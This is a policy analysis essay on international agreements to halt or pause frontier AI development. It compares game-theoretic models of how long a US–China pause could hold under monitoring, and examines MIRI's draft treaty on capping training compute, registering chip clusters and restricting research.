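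He also reframes the debate between Chayes and Chayes, who think states generally keep their promises, and Downs and colleagues, who think ambitious promises need enforcement. He argues that even if states always kept their promises, they could still refuse to make any. Cheating can harm a treaty's other members no more than leaving would, so a treaty that can deter leaving can also deter cheating. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. The Kyoto climate agreement had no such rule.

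The payoffs for AI may be different. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, argues that a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's caution. If so, four countries would gain little by holding back while a fifth raced ahead, so their threat to quit in response would be believable, and the same would be true with any number of members. The threat would discourage deliberate exits, but one reckless government, or one false alarm that the others believed, could end the whole agreement.

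*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes sense for a state only if its opponent also races, and that holding back makes the opponent much less likely to race. A state that accepts this argument still has to trust every rival to hold back. If each rival independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did would be 90 percent with one rival, 66 percent with four, and 39 percent with nine.

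### Starting with a few states and paying others to join

A partial agreement can still be worth having if restraint by some states helps. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) analyzes an arms race among three states. Each state that holds back loses 1 and creates a benefit of 2, which all three share equally.

| States that hold back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each state that arms |
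|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Each of the three states gets more by arming, whatever the others do, but if all three arm they get nothing. Two states that hold back together still gain 1/3 each, even if the third arms. In general, a coalition of *m* states out of *n* gains if *m* is greater than *n*/*r*, where *r* is the benefit that one state's restraint creates divided by what that state gives up to create it. If *r* is 2, the smallest coalition that gains is two states out of three, three out of five or six out of ten.

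The pair can then offer the third state a larger payoff to join. If it joins, the total payoff rises from 2 to 3. The pair could give it 5/3, more than the 4/3 it gets by arming, and still keep 2/3 each, twice what they had before. In Zagare's reading of the naval conferences, the United States and Britain agreed first in 1921 and 1930 and then won Japan over with concessions. In 1927 they could not agree with each other, so there was no coalition for Japan to join.

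This solution depends on the first two states staying together. Either could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by arming, so the coalition needs something else to sustain it. Zagare suggests a severe shock that unites the two states, or a member so large that it gains from restraint even if it bears most of the burden.

Zagare applies the model to a possible nuclear race among the United States, Russia and China. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that every apparent three-way arms race was really a set of two-way races, but Zagare thinks the naval competition of the 1920s shows otherwise. Two rivals can both have parity, but a third can make it impossible if each state wants as many warheads as the other two combined. Suppose three states have 1,500 warheads each, and one builds up to 3,000 to match the other two. Each of the others would then need 4,500 to do the same.

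Zagare thinks a three-way agreement is possible but would be hard to reach. In the experiments he reviews, people generally cooperated less in groups of three than in pairs. But one 1976 experiment found no simple effect of group size, and in it larger groups cooperated more if the gain from cooperation grew faster than the group.

VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating on climate change with only the twenty or so largest emitters. Even if they split between two or three competing treaties, emissions would still fall. Competing AI treaties might not help in the same way, because each bloc could worry that another was getting ahead.

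Payments for AI restraint could be access to computing power or a promise to share the profits from powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model to study such a promise. Sharing the profits makes a rival's success less painful, which in the model means a lower *e*. With μ at 4 and five teams that know everyone's capability, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.8 would cut the risk of disaster from 45 to 39 percent. If the teams knew nobody's capability, including their own, the same change would cut it from 20 percent to zero.

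### More members to watch and punish

Extra members can also make cheating harder to hide. Suppose each of the other parties has an independent 20 percent chance of discovering a secret violation. The chance that at least one of them discovers it would be 20 percent with one other party, 59 percent with four and 87 percent with nine. The last two figures would be lower if the parties all relied on the same satellites or informants.

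But if all ten governments judge each of the others separately, they make 90 judgements at every review. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate per judgement, a review would have only a 1 percent chance of passing without a false accusation. A shared inspectorate would make ten judgements, which brings the chance back to 60 percent. It could also combine the evidence. The average of nine independent estimates has one third of the random error of a single estimate, so inspectors could catch smaller violations without more false alarms. As with the Soviet tests, averaging would not remove an error that all the estimates shared.

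Nine governments can also close more markets to a violator than one can. But sanctions cost the countries that impose them money, so each government may prefer to leave them to the others. A treaty could reduce this problem by making the first penalties automatic and cheap to impose, such as cutting off the violator's access to shared computing power.

### Outsiders and the firms inside them

An outsider can weaken an agreement before it catches up with the members. Ivaldi and colleagues show that firms have less to lose from punishment if they expect a newcomer to wipe out their profits. Suppose members value next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that an outsider makes the agreement worthless. Their effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to about 0.86. In the cartel model, that can still sustain an agreement among five parties, but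 no longer among ten.

MIRI describes other ways a country outside the agreement can cause trouble. A member could secretly move its research there. So few people can advance frontier AI that even a few leading researchers moving there could give the country a large boost. Companies there avoid compliance costs, so they can undercut their competitors and lobby their government not to join. Firms in countries considering joining may then oppose the agreement too.

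Under MIRI's proposal, new members would get supervised access to the coalition's computing power and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services and be unable to buy advanced chips. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's approach and addresses Barrett's problem by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. If an outsider still came close to building superintelligence, the proposal would allow members to sabotage the project. The bombing of Iran's nuclear plants suggests how dangerous sabotage could be, and that inspectors could lose access as a result.

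Firms also complicate the count of parties. Suppose two governments sign a treaty and each has five frontier developers. Only the two governments can decide to leave, so the temptation to defect may be no greater than in any other two-party treaty. But inspectors have to review ten companies. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each company, a review would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, the same as in a treaty with ten members. Each government also has to control its own developers, and if one breaks the rules without permission, the rival government may not believe it acted alone.

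### How many states could build frontier AI now?

MIRI names the United States and China as the countries that lead in AI research, computing power and models. There are therefore probably two parties, if we count only states that already have developers at or near the frontier. MIRI doesn't estimate how many other states could catch up if they tried.

Many of them could afford a large training run. At the rental price and chip speed used earlier for the legal compute thresholds, a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the California threshold, would cost about $1.4 billion. It would also need about 79,000 H100 chips running for a year and researchers who know how to use them, both of which are much harder to get than the money.

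Only a few countries control the supply of chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. The machines that etch the smallest circuits come only from ASML in the Netherlands, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for fast memory. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined an agreement, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips. Their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

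Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea may matter more to an agreement as suppliers than as potential rivals. China, by contrast, is trying to build its own version of each step in the supply chain. An agreement without China would have a strong outsider from the start, which the INF Treaty faced only later.

The number of capable states could grow even if nobody outside the coalition gets more chips. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a system that takes 79,000 chips today would take about 2,500 after five years. MIRI expects that outsiders with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage through better algorithms, but warns that the longer governments wait to form a coalition, the harder it will be to stop outsiders.

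## How long a US–China pause could hold: the models and their assumptions

An agreement between only the United States and China would avoid most of the problems of a larger one, but each country would still have a reason to advance in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no such agreement was likely to last. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling breakout "too easy" and any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence "extremely unstable". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. He thought a government that took AI seriously enough to want a safety treaty would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good.

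### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

In Aschenbrenner's argument, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to hold back together. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They accept that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing more dangerous. A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack the data centres first. If the developers lost control of the system, no army could stop it, and even if they kept control, a handful of people would have overwhelming power over their own country.

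The 2026 essay calculates how large the risk must be for this reply to hold. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone gains *W* if all goes well and loses *D* in a disaster, which has probability *q*. The expected value of racing against a restrained rival is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while the value of joint restraint is 0. Racing is better than joint restraint only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent if the loss equals the gain, and 10 percent if the loss is nine times the gain.

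Even in a trust dilemma, where both countries do best if both hold back, a country will race if it expects its rival to. Suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a country gets 10*p* on average by holding back and 1 + *p* by racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

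In another, more demanding example, the US government believes that its own superintelligence project has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, and considers that just as bad, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would do the same, which would take good monitoring.

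### The proposal under test

The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, set out a US–China agreement called Plan A in July 2026. As Gan summarises it, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, developers could train models only in audited clusters, and both countries would make their research transparent.

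Gan's model tests whether two countries would choose to keep a pause of this kind. In its main example, the pause lasts three years instead of five and starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering, well before AI matches top experts at everything. The dates below therefore help test the reasoning behind Plan A, but they don't predict when the plan would fail.

### How long the follower needs to catch up

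In the model, one country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

A simplified version shows why. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, and that research runs at a constant speed, then

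catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

The ratio is 1 with almost no diffusion and 2 when *u* is 3.9. Nobody has measured *u* for the United States and China. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chose the diffusion rate to fit them.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. Research capacity only doubles when compute quadruples, so it doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day. Diffusion doesn't speed up as much, so the catch-up time falls only by about half, from 12 months to 5.74. By then neither country has broken any rule, and the leader's lead is unchanged. Iran's breakout time shrank in a similar way as its stock of enriched uranium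 grew, though Iran was exceeding its limits.

### What each country stands to gain

Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out successfully. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

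| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). Gan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about the risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If that risk were above 34 percent instead of 20, a successful breakout would be worth less than the 2.5 from a joint pause, and the same table would describe a trust dilemma.

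### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the rival country has a response window of *w* months. The chance that inspectors miss the programme for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A country that escapes discovery gets a payoff of 3.2. If inspectors find the programme in time, the rival restarts its own development and both countries get 1.0. The rival would carry out its threat to restart because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

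Compliance pays at least as much as cheating if

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With a 12-month window, inspectors need a detection rate of 0.032 per month, which means finding a secret programme in about 31 months on average.

Each country must also prefer monitored cooperation to racing. Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing does, but Gan assumes that monitoring at rate *m* lowers that payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

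| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. Both countries would renew the agreement at a review in month 18. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying them would leave each country worse off than a race would, so both would refuse.

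At the minimum rate needed to deter a breakout, a country that tried anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding before inspectors caught its secret programme. The threat of being caught still deters because failure is bad enough to make the average result of trying no better than complying. Holding a rival's chance of success to 10 percent would require a rate of 0.19 on the first day of the pause, more than three times the highest rate both countries would accept. At that highest acceptable rate, a breakout would still have a 51 percent chance of success.

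It also remains an equilibrium for both countries to race. If each expects the other to advance, neither gains by pausing alone, however good the treaty's terms. Gan shows that cooperation can be stable under certain conditions, but does not show that the two countries will choose it.

### What brings the date forward or pushes it back

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would still cooperate |
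|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
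| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

A slow response shortens the agreement by more than the delay itself, because the lost time comes out of a window that is already shrinking. If a government needs two months to restart its laboratories, the agreement ends eight months sooner.

Matched safety research makes joint restraint safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the payoff table lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, breakout is less tempting, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. This assumes that safety research does not make AI more capable. If some of it did, the window could shorten again.

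Cheaper monitoring could make an agreement possible when the follower has equal compute but a six-month lag. That follower catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short a window for the agreement to start at the original monitoring cost. At half the cost, the agreement needs a window of only 3.45 months, so it can start.

None of these dates comes close to Plan A's five years. The 31.8-month figure is partly due to the pause lasting three years, because after that point the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. But the catch-up time is already falling towards the required 3.45 months by then, and would probably reach it before month 40.

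The most direct remedy would be to limit the growth of computing capacity, since a pause in Gan's model has a time limit only because both countries keep adding chips. Gan also suggests a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart.

### What the model leaves out

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the assumed payoffs for survival and control, and changing them greatly changes how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expected 55 percent of control after a contested race instead of 50, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. The length of an unrestricted race to top-expert AI matters much less, since doubling it from 18 months to 36 moves the agreement's end only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

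The risk figures are also lower than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so it cannot credibly threaten to race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less likely to end in catastrophe, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In a version with much lower risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately at the original monitoring cost.

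Gan treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having won. But in the main example, the leader would still reach top-expert AI first even if it did nothing until the end of the three years and then restarted. The result therefore depends on whether a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack, or whether all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first.

The benefit of a two-year joint pause similarly depends on whether the first country to reach top-expert AI ends the danger from the other's programme. If it does, the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If both programmes run to completion, the pause cuts the risk only from 99 percent to 79 percent.

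The model has only two players, and its inspectors never raise a false alarm. It counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets that inspections might expose. Katzke and Futerman think the risk to secrets would be manageable when monitoring superintelligence development, because a large training project looks different from ordinary commercial AI and countries could keep it away from military computers. They admit this would change if developers could spread training across many small sites or needed much less compute.

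The biggest omission in Gan's model, for marginal compliance, is that it doesn't consider small violations. The cheating country runs its programme at full speed. Suppose it used only a quarter of the compute, and that this made the programme a quarter as likely to be found each month. Its research would run at half speed, so it would need at most twice as long to catch up. The chance of discovery by then would be at most 17 percent instead of 32, and the expected payoff would rise from 2.5 to at least 2.8. Monitoring that was barely enough to deter a full-speed programme would then fail to deter a smaller, slower one.

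### When staying pays and when joining pays

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* has a simpler model of an agreement enforced through devices built into AI chips. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth *V*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the side that cheats first wins with probability *p*, staying in the agreement pays as long as

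*V* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

With *V*, the value of winning, at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, a side should stay in the pause unless cheating would give it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If *V* is 2, the figure falls to 56 percent. When *d* is above 1 − 1/*V*, or one third in the first example, cheating would not be worth the risk even if it guaranteed victory. The paper gives this threshold as 1/*V*, which does not follow from its own inequality.

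Joining a pause is harder than staying in one, because one side may already be ahead when talks begin. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race and would refuse an equal agreement worth 1. It would accept if it put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent instead of 10, which would lower the race's value to 0.96. Otherwise, the follower could concede the 0.08 the leader needs and still be much better off, since it expects only 0.27 from the race.

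The hardware paper's 74 percent is close to the 68 percent in Gan's model, and the two papers assume fairly similar stakes. But the hardware paper assumes no monitoring costs and no growth in compute, so an agreement that is stable on the first day stays stable. If growing stocks of chips made a cheating country more likely to win, its *p* would rise during the pause and could eventually pass the threshold.

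The paper does discuss those stocks of chips, though not in its equations. If devices only report what a chip is doing, the other side can respond quickly to cheating, but both sides have large amounts of unrestricted compute that they could use in a sudden race. If the devices block forbidden work, that race is less likely to start, but a country that found a flaw in them could pull far ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked.

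The model may also make agreements look safer than they are, because it treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as catastrophe. The paper notes that states would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than the model assumes. The model also treats cheating as all or nothing, although the paper mentions smaller steps, such as refusing one inspection or quietly studying how to defeat the devices.

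### Pausing out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence without anyone enforcing it. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of losing control, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states suffer a loss of *C*, which can be larger than anything they could win.

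Their formulas give two thresholds for *C*. A state pauses if its rival pauses when *C* is above the lower threshold, and even if its rival races when *C* is above the higher one. The table shows both thresholds for equally capable states.

| Assumption | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, and the stronger state usually wins | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
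| Winner takes everything, but the result is less predictable | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage is 0.7, and the stronger state usually wins | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

The first row assumes two equal states and no inspector. The states would race if they thought losing control was only slightly worse than victory was good. If they thought it was twice as bad, they would be in a trust dilemma, and if they thought it was ten times as bad, each would pause whatever the other did.

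The outcome can be worse when the states are unequal, because the leader may pause while the follower races. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, with the other assumptions from the first row. Once *C* passes about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever the follower does, because it has little to gain from extra speed. But the follower will keep racing until *C* passes 3.6, since racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. Between those values, only the leader pauses. Gan's high-risk example has a similar problem, because a leader that fears catastrophe enough will not restart even when it catches the follower cheating, so more fear helps only if it also restrains the follower.

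Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that governments are paying attention, but not that any government thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, which is the kind of judgement the model requires. A government sacrifices far less by signing a declaration than by giving up a lead.

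The model can't be used to estimate how long a moratorium would last, because each state chooses only once. Its "pause" is also closer to slow, careful development than to a halt, since one of the two states still wins. A follower therefore has less to gain from joint restraint than in Gan's model, where both states keep an equal share of control.

### Paying the follower in technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) describes a different bargain, in which only the follower stops research. The leader continues towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance of power. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the distance between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing permanently.

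The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader can pursue the breakthrough without competition from the follower. Both avoid some accidents, because the follower receives only designs the leader has already tested. Stafford and Trager compare this arrangement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

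When ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that the follower would race from any distance, the bargain may work only for a middle-sized gap. In one example, it suits both sides only when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win, and if the follower is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken.

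High stakes can make this bargain easier. In that example, losing the race lowers a party's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction were only 1, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would refuse to share, whatever the gap.

The paper also explains why cash may not work as well as technology. A leader that paid the follower in cash would keep pulling ahead until the follower was no longer a threat, and could then stop paying. A follower that expected this would start racing before that point, and a leader that expected the follower to race would stop paying even earlier. This reasoning can move the breakdown earlier and earlier until no deal is left, although for some parameter values cash works and technology does not.

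The same reasoning could threaten Gan's pause. If both governments can calculate that the agreement will stop being worthwhile in month 19, each has a reason to prepare before then. Gan's model cannot show whether they would, because it treats each review separately.

Monitoring matters less in Stafford and Trager's bargain than in Gan's model. In one version of the bargain, the deal holds for some parameter values even though the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research. A follower that cheats has to pay for its own research, can't openly use what it finds, and risks an accident that would expose it. If transformative AI is a long way off, the steady supply of free technology under the deal is worth more to the follower than a small chance of winning. In Gan's model, a secret programme needs only months to overtake a leader that has stopped, so inspectors have far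 less time to detect it.

### Would a longer lead help?

Katzke and Futerman don't put a number on the lead. The other four analyses reach different conclusions about it because it has a different effect in each. In Gan's model, a longer lead gives more time to respond. Without diffusion, an agreement can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind when it has as much compute as the leader, 7.3 months with half as much, or 4.9 months with a quarter. In the hardware paper, a longer lead makes the leader less willing to join. Roussel and colleagues find that equal rivals are the most likely to race, but a large gap can leave the follower racing alone. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the follower has to be close enough to worry the leader.

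A larger lead could have two effects that cancel out. The leader would have more time to catch a cheat, but it would also expect to win a larger share of a contested race. In Gan's model, that larger share reduces what the follower gains from cooperating, and raising it from 50 to 60 percent shortens the agreement from 18.9 months to 2.9. Gan calculates the two effects separately and does not link them.

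A leader that shared its discoveries to keep the follower in the agreement would also have less time to respond if the follower cheated, because faster diffusion helps the follower catch up. In Gan's model, halving the speed of diffusion would lengthen the initial response window from 12 months to almost 15.

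## A draft treaty capping AI training, and how it could be checked

A pause between the United States and China would need a text saying what it forbids and how each side could check the other. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would ban large training runs until developers can build superintelligence safely, which the researchers think could take decades. They call their numbers best guesses and concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

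### Three sizes of training run

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer discloses its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and waits for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The articles require approval for the middle tier, but the commentary describes only a reporting requirement, so negotiators would have to settle which rule applies. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Although the treaty could not recall those models, it could limit how much developers change them.

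The cap of 10^24 operations is low. That much training costs about $1.4 million at the rental price used earlier, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues list two models whose training would have exceeded the cap, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would therefore be deep in Downs and colleagues' sense. It would also start with a safety margin, because developers have already released models trained with several times the capped amount without a catastrophe. A run 10 percent over the cap would therefore add little danger at first.

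The draft has to define an operation, just as the interwar navies had to define a ton. Chips can work faster by using less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that these operations count for less. The draft counts the raw total or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

The middle tier deals with developers who train just below the cap. A run of 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP can be lawful, but inspectors see the code before the run starts, much as US officials review chips just below the export threshold. The draft doesn't say whether several runs that build on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse approval if they saw the total compute rising, but they would need an agreed rule to do so consistently. Either country's inspectors could also delay a rival's harmless project.

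Arguments about purpose weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft treaty avoids them by presuming that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors have to prove only what happened. But the presumption applies equally to a run 1 percent over the cap and to one a thousand times larger, so a small measurement error could lead to an accusation of trying to build superintelligence.

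### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a fixed cap weakens. Scher and colleagues rely on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 5.3 times. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

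Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, by the same study's estimate. The table therefore also includes two faster rates, to test the cap against them.

| Improvement each year | Value of the same compute after three years | Cap needed by then to hold capability constant | Value after three years if progress runs at half speed |
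|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 times |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 15 times |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 64 times |

At the slowest of these rates, after a little over three years, a run at the cap would match the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3.1. At the two faster rates, a cap lowered to keep pace would fall below 10^22 FLOP within three years, which is in the range the draft leaves unmonitored.

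The last column shows why the draft restricts research as well as compute. If a research ban doubled the time each improvement took, a gain of threefold a year would compound to about fivefold over three years instead of 27-fold. A ban might slow progress this much because fewer people would work on training methods, nobody could publish new ones, and the cap itself would prevent large experiments. But nobody has tried such a ban, and it could not undo discoveries made before the treaty began. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that progress would continue under a compute cap through better data and algorithms.

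The draft also lets the head of its technical body lower the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. To cancel out a threefold annual improvement, the cap would have to fall by about 9 percent a month. A sixteenfold improvement would require a monthly cut of about 21 percent.

This is much faster than the 12 to 37 months that the US government took to close gaps in its chip rules. The technical body could also test models from the middle tier to see how capable a model a given amount of compute can now produce. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) stresses that a governing body needs this kind of expertise to keep up with advances. However, a party that gained from an outdated cap could restore it after 30 days by refusing to agree to the lower one.

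### Finding the chips

A data centre that lawfully runs a chatbot could also train a forbidden model. The draft treaty would let owners keep their chips, but every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

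The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast a cluster could reach the cap and how soon authorities could register it.

| Size of cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration | Would satellites help find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
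| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

Authorities would find clusters of most sizes at about the time they could complete one training run at the cap. The draft requires registration within 120 days, but its authors expect some of the smallest clusters to take until the second year. An honest government could therefore miss the deadline, and its rivals would have to decide whether it was hiding something.

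The draft exempts clusters of 16 H100s or fewer from monitoring. It forbids owners to avoid monitoring by splitting up larger clusters, linking small ones, or moving chips between sites. Better algorithms would make the exempt clusters more dangerous over time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the exemption would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues conclude that without a research ban, monitoring could work for only a few years before ordinary computers became dangerous.

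The first count might also miss many chips. The same researchers estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Governments could compare sales records with declared stocks, but the US export agency already has trouble enforcing its current rules. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) attributes this to a small budget and outdated technology, and says the $450 million requested for 2027 probably would not fully solve the problem.

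Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. The draft also allows the coalition to cap annual chip production so that members could not stockpile chips for a quick breakout. A cap would address the growth in computing capacity that limits how long Gan's pause could last, but only if both the United States and China agreed to it.

### Restricting research

The research rules target developers who stay under the compute cap but find ways to get more from the compute they are allowed. They cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, new approaches beyond machine learning, and improved AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Members could not publish, fund or teach banned research. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specialised work would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

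Under the draft, a division of the technical body would still have to decide when a medical project had become general research. It could also answer researchers' questions and move the boundary. Its decisions would matter most for work that makes a model both safer and more capable.

Inspectors could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI specialists work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could also examine the code used in middle-tier training runs. An unfamiliar technique there would probably mean that someone had done forbidden research.

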